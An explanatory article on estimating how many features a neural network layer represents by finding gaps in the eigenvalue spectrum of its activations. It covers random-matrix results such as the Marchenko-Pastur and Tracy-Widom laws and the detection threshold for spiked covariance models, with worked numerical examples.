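# When an eigenvalue gap reveals how many features a neural network uses

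## Why would a gap between eigenvalues count features?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, often describe activations as built from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a sentence or the presence of a curve in an image. They usually do not know which features a trained network represents or how many there are.

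One proposed way to estimate the number of features is to summarise the network's activations in a matrix, list the matrix's eigenvalues (explained below) in decreasing order, and look for a sudden drop, called an eigenvalue gap. The number of eigenvalues before the drop is the estimate. A few lines of algebra show that this estimate is exactly right in the simplest setting, although that setting involves substantial assumptions.

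### Activations and features

A layer of d neurons gives d numbers per input, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe features as directions in this space. If an input has the value fᵢ on feature i, and wᵢ is that feature's direction, the activations are

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₖwₖ

where k is the number of features. The feature values can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the assumption that a layer's activations approximately take this form.

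The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. They objected to the first because it does not separate "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of the two. A count based on that definition would include all four.

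### Covariance and eigenvalues

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through the network and records the activations for each one. The variance of one coordinate is the average squared difference from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their differences from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. The activation covariance is the d-by-d matrix C of these variances and covariances, with the variances on the diagonal.

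An eigenvector of C is a direction u that C only stretches, so Cu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) derive in *Principal component analysis*. The first eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance. Their worked example is a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first direction, roughly overall size, accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and the second, an aspect of shape, accounts for 16.7%. This suggests that the teeth differ in two ways, and the feature count relies on the same kind of inference.

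C can be the population covariance, which is taken over the whole distribution of inputs, or the sample covariance, which is estimated from n inputs. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, stress the difference because sampling noise alone spreads the sample eigenvalues apart when d is comparable to n. The ideal case below uses population eigenvalues.

### The ideal case

We assume k uncorrelated features with variances v₁, …, vₖ and linearly independent directions, meaning that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. We also assume noise that is uncorrelated with the features and has the same small variance σ² in every direction. We can then derive the population covariance in three steps.

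1. Because the features are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise, all the cross terms average to zero. What remains is C = S + σ²I, where S = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + vₖwₖwₖᵀ is the part due to the features and I is the identity matrix.
2. Along a unit direction u, the features contribute the variance v₁(u·w₁)² + … + vₖ(u·wₖ)². This is zero if u is at right angles to every wᵢ and positive if u lies in the space that the wᵢ span. Independent directions span exactly k dimensions, so S has k positive eigenvalues, μ₁ to μₖ, and d − k zeros.
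3. Adding σ²I raises every eigenvalue by σ² and leaves the eigenvectors as they were.

The k largest eigenvalues of C are therefore μ₁ + σ², …, μₖ + σ², and the remaining d − k all equal σ². Statisticians call this a spiked model, and they used it long before it was applied to neural networks. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013), a study of microscope images, gives the same eigenvalues, with signal variance plus noise variance for the first k and noise variance alone for the rest. Johnstone and Paul illustrate the model with heartbeat traces, in which each beat is an average beat plus a few modes of variation and measurement noise.

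In a small example with d = 3 and k = 2, both features have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. If the features lie along the first two axes, the eigenvalues are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, with a clear drop after the second.

If the second feature is tilted towards the first, so that w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the covariance matrix has the rows (1.46, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.74, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), and its eigenvalues are 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1. Two eigenvalues are still above the floor, but the largest drop is now from 1.7 to 0.5, and anyone who cut the list there would count one feature. The right place to cut is where the floor starts, but with only one eigenvalue in the floor, nobody could see that it is flat. In a layer of ten dimensions, the list would be 1.7, 0.5 and eight values of 0.1, which would make the floor much easier to see. *On determining the number of spikes in a high-dimensional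 spiked population model* (Passemier and Yao, 2011) therefore looks for the point at which successive drops become small, rather than for the largest drop.

The tilted case also shows that counting features does not identify them. Its first two eigenvectors point along (2, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and neither is a feature direction. They could not both be, because eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are at right angles and these features are not. The number of raised eigenvalues gives only the dimension of the space that the features span.

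### Three kinds of matrix

Researchers look for gaps in other matrices too, and an eigenvector means something different in each.

The recorded activations form a matrix X with one row for each of the n inputs, and each column is centred by subtracting its mean. The covariance is XᵀX/n. The n-by-n matrix XXᵀ is a kernel, a table of how similar each input is to each other input, measured by the inner product of their activations. Its eigenvectors have one entry per input. Jolliffe and Cadima explain that XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so apart from the factor n, a gap falls at the same place in the covariance and the kernel. Without centring, the mean activation adds a term that can produce a large eigenvalue reflecting no variation between inputs.

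A learned kernel replaces the activations with another quantity that the trained network computes for each input. The main example is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), which uses the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a network with a single output, these derivatives form a Jacobian J with one row per input and one column per parameter, and the eNTK is JJᵀ. It gives two inputs a high similarity if the same small changes to the parameters would change the output on both.

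Lin (2025) compared the leading eigenvectors of this kernel with features known in advance in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*. Lin points out that each eigenvector at least has the right form for a feature, since it assigns a number to every input in the original set. The kernel can extend that assignment to new inputs. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) goes further and treats the few leading directions of a trained kernel as the most significant features the kernel can resolve.

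JᵀJ has a row and a column for every parameter. It is a Gram matrix, meaning that its entries are the inner products between the columns of J. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ, but its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space. Differentiating the outputs with respect to the input instead of the parameters gives a Gram matrix whose eigenvectors are directions in input space.

| Matrix | Size | An eigenvector is | A large eigenvalue means |
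|---|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance, XᵀX/n | d × d | a direction in activation space | activations vary strongly along it |
| Activation kernel, XXᵀ | n × n | a pattern over inputs | activations differ strongly between inputs in this pattern |
| eNTK, JJᵀ | n × n | a pattern over inputs | small parameter changes easily move the outputs in this pattern |
| Parameter Gram matrix, JᵀJ | parameters × parameters | a direction in parameter space | moving the parameters along it changes the outputs strongly |
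| Input Gram matrix | input size × input size | a direction in input space | moving the input along it changes the outputs strongly |

The ideal-case result applies to the first two rows. The derivation above doesn't use derivatives, so we would need a separate reason to expect the Jacobian matrices to have one large eigenvalue per feature.

### Four numbers

The question "How many features?" can have at least four different answers for the same layer. In the tilted example, all of them are small enough to work out.

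The rank of the covariance matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. In the example the rank is 3, although there are two features, because noise adds variance in every direction. In a sample, the rank can depend more on the number of inputs recorded than on the network. A layer of 4,000 dimensions recorded on 1,000 inputs has a centred sample covariance of rank at most 999, whatever the layer represents.

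Another count is the number of directions that a researcher can distinguish from noise in a given sample. In the example, this number is 2 with plenty of data but could be 1 with very little, because the direction with variance 0.5 is harder to distinguish from noise. Collecting more inputs can increase this number without changing the network.

The layer represents 2 features by construction. In a real network, the number of features depends on what one takes a feature to be, and it may differ from the number of directions even when the directions are counted accurately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences generated jointly by five hidden, independent processes. Three numbers with one constraint describe the state of each process, which leaves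 two free dimensions, so the theory predicted ten dimensions if the network kept the processes apart and 242 if it tracked every combination jointly. About ten directions held 95% of the variance of the activations. Ten is a good count of the directions, but it is twice the number of processes. This count came from a percentage cut-off rather than an eigenvalue gap, but the same mismatch can arise with a gap.

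The last count is the number of features that the network uses in its computation. If the next layer's output depends on the first feature but not the second, this count is 1. The covariance C can't reveal this, because it depends on the activations alone and not on the weights that the next layer applies to them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that separates use from weaker claims. The claim that some decoder can extract information about a feature from the activations is weak. It is different from the claim that one can recover the feature's value accurately, or identify its direction. To show that the network uses the feature, one has to change it and observe a change in behaviour. The Jacobian matrices do depend on later weights, which is part of their appeal, but Lin describes the eNTK results as correlational because they lack such an intervention.

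### The inference and its premises

The step from a gap to a count is an argument about represented features, and it needs four premises.

1. The researcher knows what eigenvalues the noise would produce if the layer represented no features.
2. Every feature is strong enough to raise an eigenvalue visibly above that noise, given d and n.
3. Each feature has exactly one direction, and the directions are linearly independent.
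4. There are no more features than dimensions.

If all four hold, the number of eigenvalues above the noise equals the number of features.

The ideal case met the first premise by assuming uniform noise, but whether noise is uniform depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that in some layers one can apply an invertible linear transformation to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow, without changing what the network computes. If we stretch the third axis of the untilted example by a factor of about 3.3 and let the next layer undo the stretch, the noise variance on that axis rises from 0.1 to 1.1. All three eigenvalues are then 1.1 and the gap disappears, though the network has the same two features and gives the same outputs. Someone who knew the new noise variances could correct for them, but someone who assumed uniform noise would detect no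 features.

The second premise concerns the features jointly, because it requires even the weakest direction of S to be strong. Both correlation between features and overlap between their directions can weaken that direction. The derivation assumed uncorrelated features, but correlation does not change the number of raised eigenvalues unless one feature is an exact linear function of the others. It does change their sizes. If the two untilted features have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues become 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The second eigenvalue is then close to the noise floor of 0.1, even though each feature still has ten times the variance of the noise.

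If the third premise fails, the count can be too high or too low. A feature that occupies two dimensions, like each process in the experiment by Shai and colleagues, raises two eigenvalues and is counted twice. Three features whose directions lie in one plane raise only two eigenvalues and are counted as two, even if the layer has hundreds of unused dimensions.

The fourth premise follows from the third, because d dimensions hold at most d independent directions. It deserves separate mention because many researchers think that real networks violate it through superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A d-by-d matrix has d eigenvalues, so a gap in its spectrum cannot give a count larger than d. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual measures of effective dimension count a representation's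 significant dimensions and do not directly measure how many features the network packs into each neuron. With k = d independent features, every eigenvalue is raised, which leaves no floor and therefore no gap. The method needs at least one dimension that the features leave empty, and preferably many.

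## What does the spectrum look like when the data are only noise?

The first premise of the feature count requires knowing which eigenvalues noise alone would produce. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, all d population eigenvalues equal σ², but the eigenvalues computed from a sample of that noise are unequal.

*On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives an example with ten samples in ten dimensions. Every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, so every population eigenvalue is 1. In one such dataset, the largest sample eigenvalue was 3.07, the next two were 1.40 and 1.12, and the other seven ranged from 0.78 down to 0.003. The largest is about a thousand times the smallest, and the drop after the first is nearly five times the next largest drop. Counting the eigenvalues above the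 largest drop would therefore give one feature, although the data contain none.

### Why equal eigenvalues spread out

A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose both true variances are 1 and the true covariance is 0, but a sample gives variances of 1.05 and 0.95 and a covariance of 0.05. The sample eigenvalues are then 1 ± √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1.07 and 0.93. Reversing the sign of the covariance or swapping the two variances gives the same eigenvalues. They are equal only if the sample variances are exactly equal and the sample covariance is exactly zero, so sampling error in either direction separates them. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, a later review by Johnstone, describes this as repulsion. The joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains the difference between every pair of them as a factor, which makes nearly equal eigenvalues improbable.

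With more dimensions there are more errors to add up. If d = 1,000, n = 4,000 and the noise has variance 1, each sample covariance has a typical error of only 1/√4,000, or 0.016. But the matrix has a million entries, and their squared errors add up to about d²/n = 250. Because the matrix is symmetric, that sum equals the sum of the squared deviations of the eigenvalues from 1. The average squared deviation over the 1,000 eigenvalues is therefore 0.25, so a typical eigenvalue is off by 0.5. In general the average squared deviation is about d/n, so the ratio γ = d/n matters more than n does, and 4,000 samples, which would be plenty for ten dimensions, are few for a thousand.

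### The Marchenko-Pastur law

In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out the shape of the whole spread. Their law applies to an n-by-d data matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ². The entries need not be normally distributed. As d and n grow in a fixed ratio γ, the histogram of the sample eigenvalues approaches the density

f(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πγσ²λ), for λ between a and b,

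where the edges are a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)². Outside the edges the density is zero. This is the bulk, the continuous mass of sample eigenvalues that noise alone produces.

In the example, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. The sample eigenvalues fill the range between these edges, even though every true eigenvalue is 1. Integrating the density gives about 186 of the thousand sample eigenvalues below 0.5 and about 34 above 2. The range narrows slowly as data are added. With four million inputs instead of four thousand, the bulk would still run from 0.97 to 1.03.

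If d exceeds n, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the sample eigenvalues are exactly zero. In the earlier case of 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, γ is 4, so about 3,000 eigenvalues are zero and noise spreads the others between σ² and 9σ². The spectrum drops sharply to zero near the thousandth eigenvalue, and this drop is easy to mistake for a gap between features and noise.

The law describes proportions, so it would still hold if a few eigenvalues out of a thousand lay far above the upper edge. Judging whether an eigenvalue is too large to be noise therefore requires a separate result about the largest noise eigenvalue. Johnstone's 2001 paper reports that this eigenvalue approaches the upper edge as the matrix grows, provided that the entries have mean zero and a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth powers). In a finite sample, it falls near the edge and can be above or below it.

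### The largest noise eigenvalue

The Tracy-Widom law describes where it lands. Tracy and Widom first found this distribution for the largest eigenvalue of another type of random matrix, and Johnstone proved that it also holds for sample covariances of normally distributed noise. For σ² = 1, define a centre c and a scale s by

c = (√(n − 1) + √d)² / n

s = (√(n − 1) + √d) × (1/√(n − 1) + 1/√d)^(1/3) / n

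and multiply both by σ² if the variance is different. When d and n are large, (λ₁ − c)/s approximately follows the Tracy-Widom distribution, where λ₁ is the largest sample eigenvalue. The distribution has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27, and it leans to the right.

For d = 1,000 and n = 4,000, the square roots are 63.24 and 31.62, which give c = 2.2496 and s = 0.0086. The largest noise eigenvalue then averages about 2.239 and varies between samples with a standard deviation of only about 0.011. According to Johnstone's review, this variation shrinks relative to the eigenvalue as n^(−2/3), whereas the error of an ordinary average shrinks as n^(−1/2). The review attributes the difference to repulsion, which constrains the top eigenvalue.

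To test whether the data are pure noise, one subtracts c from the largest eigenvalue, divides by s, and compares the result with a percentile of the Tracy-Widom distribution, which is 0.98 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 2.02 for a 1% chance. In the example, these percentiles correspond to limits of 2.258 and 2.267 on the largest eigenvalue. The Marchenko-Pastur edge of 2.25 would be a poor limit, since the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds it in roughly one sample in six. The difference between the edge and the test's limits matters more in small samples. Johnstone's review considers a largest eigenvalue of 4.25 from ten samples in ten dimensions, where the edge is 4, and finds that noise alone would give a value at least that extreme about 6% of the time.

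The approximation works well at the sizes relevant here. *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view* (Saccenti and Timmerman, 2017) reports that the nominal 5% test gave false alarms in 5.9% of samples in simulations of pure noise with n = d = 300. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue* (Ma, 2008) shows that replacing n − 1 and d in the formulas with n − ½ and d − ½ makes the error shrink faster as the matrix grows. With 20 samples in 5 dimensions, this change improved the share of simulated eigenvalues below the nominal 95% point from 96.0% to 95.2%. For a layer of 1,000 dimensions it makes no practical difference, since both versions give a 5% limit of 2.258.

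El Karoui, in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, extended the law to cases where d/n tends to zero or infinity, so it also covers a layer recorded on many millions of inputs. When d is larger than n, one swaps them in the formulas for the centre and scale but still divides by the number of samples. The swap works because exchanging the two dimensions changes only the eigenvalues that are forced to be zero (*Asymptotic Expansions of the Limit Laws of Gaussian and Laguerre (Wishart) Ensembles*, 2024).

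The distribution of the entries matters more. Soshnikov, in *A Note on Universality of the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalues*, extended the Tracy-Widom law to some data that are not normally distributed, when n and d are nearly equal. But heavy-tailed entries, where extreme values are fairly common, can produce very different top eigenvalues. For entries from the Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, the largest eigenvalues do not follow the Tracy-Widom law. Whether a network's activations are close enough to independent, light-tailed noise is discussed later, with the choice of baseline.

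### How large are the gaps in pure noise?

Eigenvalues are sparsest at the top of the bulk, where the density falls to zero in proportion to √(b − λ). The expected number of eigenvalues within a distance t of the upper edge is therefore proportional to d × t^(3/2). This number equals one when t is proportional to d^(−2/3), the same order as the scale s. Johnstone uses this argument to explain why the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on that scale. The argument also implies that the top few noise eigenvalues are about that far apart.

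More exact results agree. *Joint distribution of the first and second eigenvalues at the soft edge* (Witte, Bornemann and Forrester, 2012) derives the full distribution of the gap between the two largest eigenvalues for complex-valued data, where the mathematics is easier. The gap is typically of order one in units of the Tracy-Widom scale. Activations are real-valued, and for real data the formulas in *On the Numerical Evaluation of Distributions in Random Matrix Theory* (2009) give averages on that scale of about −1.21 for the largest eigenvalue and −3.26 for the second-largest. The average gap is therefore about two units.

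In the running example, two units equal about 0.018. Neighbouring eigenvalues in the middle of the bulk, near λ = 1, are about 0.0016 apart. The first drop in the ordered list is therefore typically about ten times as large as most of the later ones, even though no feature is present. If a gap is any drop that is large compared with the others, pure noise often has one at the top of the spectrum.

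The gaps also grow quickly as the data matrix gets smaller. Every row of the table has four samples per dimension and σ² = 1, so the Marchenko-Pastur edge is always 2.25. The figures are approximations for large matrices, and the first row is rough.

| d | n | Scale s | Average gap between the two largest noise eigenvalues | 5% limit for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.39 |
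| 100 | 400 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.0086 | 0.018 | 2.258 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0038 | 2.252 |

A drop of 0.3 after the first eigenvalue would be unremarkable for the matrix in the first row. For the matrix in the third row, the same drop would be about 35 scale units, far more than this kind of noise would plausibly produce. The two plots could look much the same near the top, so a reader would need the values of d and n to know which drop to take seriously.

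The ten-by-ten example shows that a gap can mislead even when the top eigenvalue is ordinary. The drop from 3.07 to 1.40 is about three times the scale of 0.53, which is somewhat more than average. The largest noise eigenvalue for a matrix of this size averages about 3.15, so 3.07 is slightly low. The drop is large because the second eigenvalue, which averages about 2.1, is even further below its average. The top eigenvalue is below 4.3, the 5% limit for the test of the largest eigenvalue, so the test correctly gives a negative result.

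### When the noise variance is unknown

All the limits so far assume that σ² is known. In a real layer it has to be estimated from the same data, and *Noise Estimation in the Spiked Covariance Model* (2014) observes that principal component analysis in high dimensions usually depends on a good estimate. The edge and the Tracy-Widom scale are both proportional to σ², so an estimate that is 1% too low makes both of them 1% too low.

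An error of 1% matters because the largest noise eigenvalue varies so little. In the running example, an estimate that is 1% too low would reduce the 5% limit from 2.258 to 2.235, which is below the average largest noise eigenvalue. The test would then give a false alarm in about 60% of samples instead of 5%. An estimate that is 1% too high would raise the limit to 2.281 and could make the test miss a weak feature.

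Chance is unlikely to cause an error that large, because with four million independent entries the average variance has a standard error of only 0.07%. Systematic error is the greater risk. It can arise because the researcher has to separate the noise from the features before knowing how many features there are.

The obvious estimate is the average of the eigenvalues that remain after one removes the k largest. If k is too small, features stay in the average and raise it. Even with the right k, the average tends to be too low. A feature's sample eigenvalue is larger than its population eigenvalue on average, because it picks up some of the noise variance, and this leaves less for the others. Passemier, Li and Yao (2013), in *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis*, calculated the shortfall as approximately

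σ²γ(k + σ²/μ₁ + … + σ²/μₖ) / (d − k)

where μᵢ is the variance that the features add along the i-th direction. The formula assumes that all k directions are strong enough to stand clear of the bulk. In their simulations with σ² = 4, three strong directions and d = n = 100, the plain average came to 3.85. Adding back an estimate of the shortfall brought it to 4.00. With d = n = 800 the plain average was already 3.98, so the correction matters most for small matrices or many features. *A universal test on spikes in a high-dimensional generalized spiked model* (2022) derives a similar correction for a broader class of models.

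Passemier and colleagues compared their estimate with three others. Kritchman and Nadler's method solves for the noise variance and the feature variances together, and it did almost as well. Another method divides the median of the remaining eigenvalues by the median of the Marchenko-Pastur law for σ² = 1. The division is necessary because the law is skewed, so its median is below σ² (about 0.92 for γ = 0.25). The third uses the median variance of the individual coordinates. Both median methods were clearly less accurate in these simulations, where the noise was uniform and k was known. However, a small mistake in k hardly changes the median of the eigenvalues. The median of the coordinate variances seems riskier for neural networks, because a feature spread across most neurons raises most of those variances.

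The further an eigenvalue lies from the limit, the less precision a researcher needs. Johnstone analysed 162 recordings of a speech sound, each described by 256 numbers, in which three eigenvalues were plainly larger than the rest. Johnstone estimated the noise variance by averaging the remaining eigenvalues, then used it to calculate a 1% limit of 1,768 for the fourth eigenvalue (without dividing by n). The observed value was 3,447. The noise variance would have to be nearly twice the estimate for the limit to reach that value, so the errors discussed here could not explain the excess. Johnstone concluded that the remaining variances were not all equal, but the cause could be either a fourth component or noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

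## How strong must a feature be before it shows as a separate eigenvalue?

A feature adds variance along its direction. If it adds enough, one sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk. Otherwise, the top of the sample spectrum looks just as it would without the feature, even though the population covariance has a raised eigenvalue.

Johnstone introduced the spiked model, the ideal case described earlier, in the 2001 paper and asked whether a few large population eigenvalues would also raise the sample eigenvalues ranked below them. He proved that they do not when the data are normally distributed. With k large population eigenvalues, the (k + 1)th sample eigenvalue is less likely to exceed any given limit than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in d − k dimensions. Strong features therefore don't create spurious outliers, at least when the noise is uniform, but this result doesn't establish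 whether every feature creates a genuine one.

### The threshold

Let the noise variance be 1, and let l be the variance along a feature's direction, including the noise. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and at right angles, so each has its own population eigenvalue l. If d and n grow while k and the ratio γ = d/n stay fixed, there are two cases.

- If l is at most 1 + √γ, the feature produces no outlier. The largest eigenvalue that it could have raised stays at the edge of the bulk, (1 + √γ)².
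- If l exceeds 1 + √γ, the feature produces one outlier, at l(1 + γ/(l − 1)).

The sample eigenvector that belongs to the outlier does not point exactly along the feature. The squared overlap, which is the squared inner product of the two unit vectors, approaches

(1 − γ/(l − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(l − 1))

above the threshold and zero below it. A value of 1 would mean that the directions coincide, and a value of 0 that they are at right angles.

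In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) established the transition for complex-valued normal data, but activations are real-valued and often far from normal. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) proved the same threshold and outlier position for real data, assuming only that the underlying entries are independent and have a finite fourth moment. In *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, Paul (2007) showed that for real normal data an outlier's position is normally distributed across samples. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) collects these results and the overlap formula, again without assuming normality.

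The formulas are exact only in the limit of large sizes, but they work well at moderate ones. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions with population eigenvalues of 4 and 3. The theory predicts outliers at 4.67 and 3.75. Normal data gave 4.59 and 3.78, and data whose underlying entries were all −1 or 1 gave 4.67 and 3.76. With 200 samples in 100 dimensions, the errors were as large as 0.2.

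Johnstone and Paul point out that the threshold lies inside the bulk. With γ = 0.25, the threshold is 1.5 and the bulk extends to 2.25. A direction with a true variance of 2 therefore produces an outlier, even though pure noise also produces sample eigenvalues above 2.

### Why there is a threshold

Johnstone and Yang give an argument for several features at once, and it is short when there is only one. Choose axes so that the feature lies along the first. The sample covariance then has three parts: the sample variance s along the first axis, a list b of the sample covariances between the first axis and each of the others, and the sample covariance matrix N of the other axes, which contain only noise. If a sample eigenvector has first entry u and remaining entries v, the eigenvalue equation splits into two:

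su + bᵀv = λu

bu + Nv = λv

Solving the second for v and substituting into the first gives

λ = s + bᵀ(λI − N)⁻¹b

With many samples, s is close to l. The population values of b are all zero. The sample values are small but not zero, and there are d − 1 of them. Along an eigenvector of N with eigenvalue ν, the squared sample covariance with the feature averages lν/n. Adding these contributions over all the noise directions gives approximately

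λ = l(1 + γA(λ))

where A(λ) is the average of ν/(λ − ν) over the noise eigenvalues. The second term is the noise variance that the outlier picks up, because the sample eigenvector tilts towards noise that happens to correlate with the feature in this sample. If we calculate A(λ) from the Marchenko-Pastur law and solve for λ, we get the outlier formula.

As λ falls towards the edge of the bulk, the terms with ν near the edge become very large, but so few noise eigenvalues lie there that the average rises only to 1/√γ. The right-hand side is therefore at most l(1 + √γ) for any λ outside the bulk. An outlier must lie above (1 + √γ)², so a solution exists only if l(1 + √γ) > (1 + √γ)², which gives the threshold l > 1 + √γ. For l = 1.4 and γ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 2.1, but an outlier would have to be above 2.25.

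The overlap follows from the length of v and equals 1/(1 + lγB(λ)), where B(λ) is the average of ν/(λ − ν)². This average grows without limit as λ approaches the edge, so the overlap shrinks gradually to zero as the feature weakens towards the threshold. The eigenvector of a feature just above the threshold is therefore mostly noise.

### Four features in a thousand dimensions

The running example had d = 1,000, n = 4,000 and noise of variance 1. We now add four features with total variances of 10, 5, 2 and 1.4. The population eigenvalues are these four numbers followed by 996 ones, so anyone who knew them would count four features.

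| Total variance l | Expected sample eigenvalue | Standard deviation between samples | Squared overlap | Angle from true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.28 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 10° |
| 5 | 5.31 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 16° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 39° |
| 1.4 | none outside the bulk | – | 0 | 90° |

A sample has three outlier eigenvalues above a bulk that ends near 2.25. The third is easy to tell from noise because it lies about six of its standard deviations above 2.258, the 5% limit for the largest noise eigenvalue. But the drop from it to the bulk is only about 0.25, compared with 4.97 between the first two outliers, which matters for any counting rule based on the size of the drops.

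The fourth feature's extra variance of 0.4 is still in the data, but it is spread thinly over the bulk eigenvalues. The fourth sample eigenvector would not reveal the feature either, because the two are nearly at right angles.

The standard deviations in the table come from the formula √(2l²(1 − γ/(l − 1)²)/n), which holds for normal data. For other distributions, Johnstone and Yang add a term that depends on the feature's fourth moment, so the eigenvalue of a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large varies more between samples.

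The outlier formula also works in reverse. Solving it for l gives

l = (λ + 1 − γ + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ)) / 2

so an outlier at 2.50 points to a true variance of 2. Without this correction, a researcher would overestimate the variance that the feature adds by half, as 1.5 instead of 1.

Recording more inputs lowers the threshold. The fourth feature needs √γ to be below 0.4, which means more than 1,000/0.16 = 6,250 inputs.

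| Inputs n | Edge of the bulk | Fourth feature's eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.25 | in the bulk | 0 |
| 6,250 | 1.96 | at the edge | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 1.50 | 1.575 | 0.61 |
| 40,000 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

In practice the feature needs well over 6,250 inputs to be detected reliably. At 10,000 its expected eigenvalue is 1.75, only about one standard deviation above the 5% noise limit of 1.737, so the test would miss it in some samples. The transition is sharp only in the limit of large n. Johnstone and Paul describe an intermediate zone around the threshold in which the top eigenvalue follows neither the noise distribution nor the normal one. The zone's width is of order n^(−1/3), which is about 0.06 for n = 4,000.

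In general, when the noise variance is 1, a feature that adds variance h needs more than d/h² inputs to show as a separate eigenvalue, so halving h quadruples the number required. In 1,000 dimensions, a feature with h = 0.1 needs over 100,000 inputs and one with h = 0.01 needs over ten million. If a layer has many weak features, the count of separate eigenvalues will keep rising as the researcher records more inputs. A count that stays the same over a modest range of n may still rise at larger n.

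The threshold applies to the eigenvalues of the combined feature covariance, not to the features one at a time. The tilted pair in the first example had variance 1 each, but their combined eigenvalues were 1.6 and 0.4. Adding noise of variance 1 gives total variances of 2.6 and 1.4. With γ = 0.25, either feature alone would produce an outlier, but together they produce only one, near 3.0.

All these formulas assume that k is small compared with d. A layer with hundreds of features in a thousand dimensions would not fit this model well, because the features would change the shape of the bulk.

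### Total variance and excess variance

The threshold for the total variance l is 1 + √γ, so the threshold for the excess variance h = l − 1 is √γ. Many papers state only one of these thresholds, and their symbols differ. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, and Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, use the excess variance. *Estimation of the number of spikes using a generalized spike population model* (2018) uses both variances. It writes them with the same Greek letter and marks the excess with a tilde.

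| Source | Measure of strength | Ratio | Threshold as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baik and colleagues | total variance | γ² = n/d | 1 + 1/γ |
| Baik and Silverstein | total variance | c = d/n | 1 + √c |
| Johnstone and Yang | total variance | γ = d/n | 1 + √γ |
| Onatski and colleagues | excess variance | c = d/n | √c |
| Perry and colleagues | excess variance | γ = d/n | √γ |

Comparing either measure with the other's threshold gives wrong answers in the running example. The fourth feature is hidden, but it would seem visible if its total variance of 1.4 were compared with √γ = 0.5, the threshold for excess variance. The third feature is visible, but it would seem hidden if its excess variance of 1 were compared with 1 + √γ = 1.5, the threshold for total variance. If the noise variance is σ² instead of 1, both thresholds scale by σ².

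The overlap is also easy to misread. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the formula in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio, the excess variance divided by the noise variance. The result is the squared cosine of the angle, although the paper calls it the cosine. For the third feature, reading 0.60 as the cosine would give an angle of 53° instead of 39°.

### What is possible below the threshold

When a feature's strength is below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would without the feature. A test based on that eigenvalue with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore gives an alarm only about 5% of the time when the feature is present.

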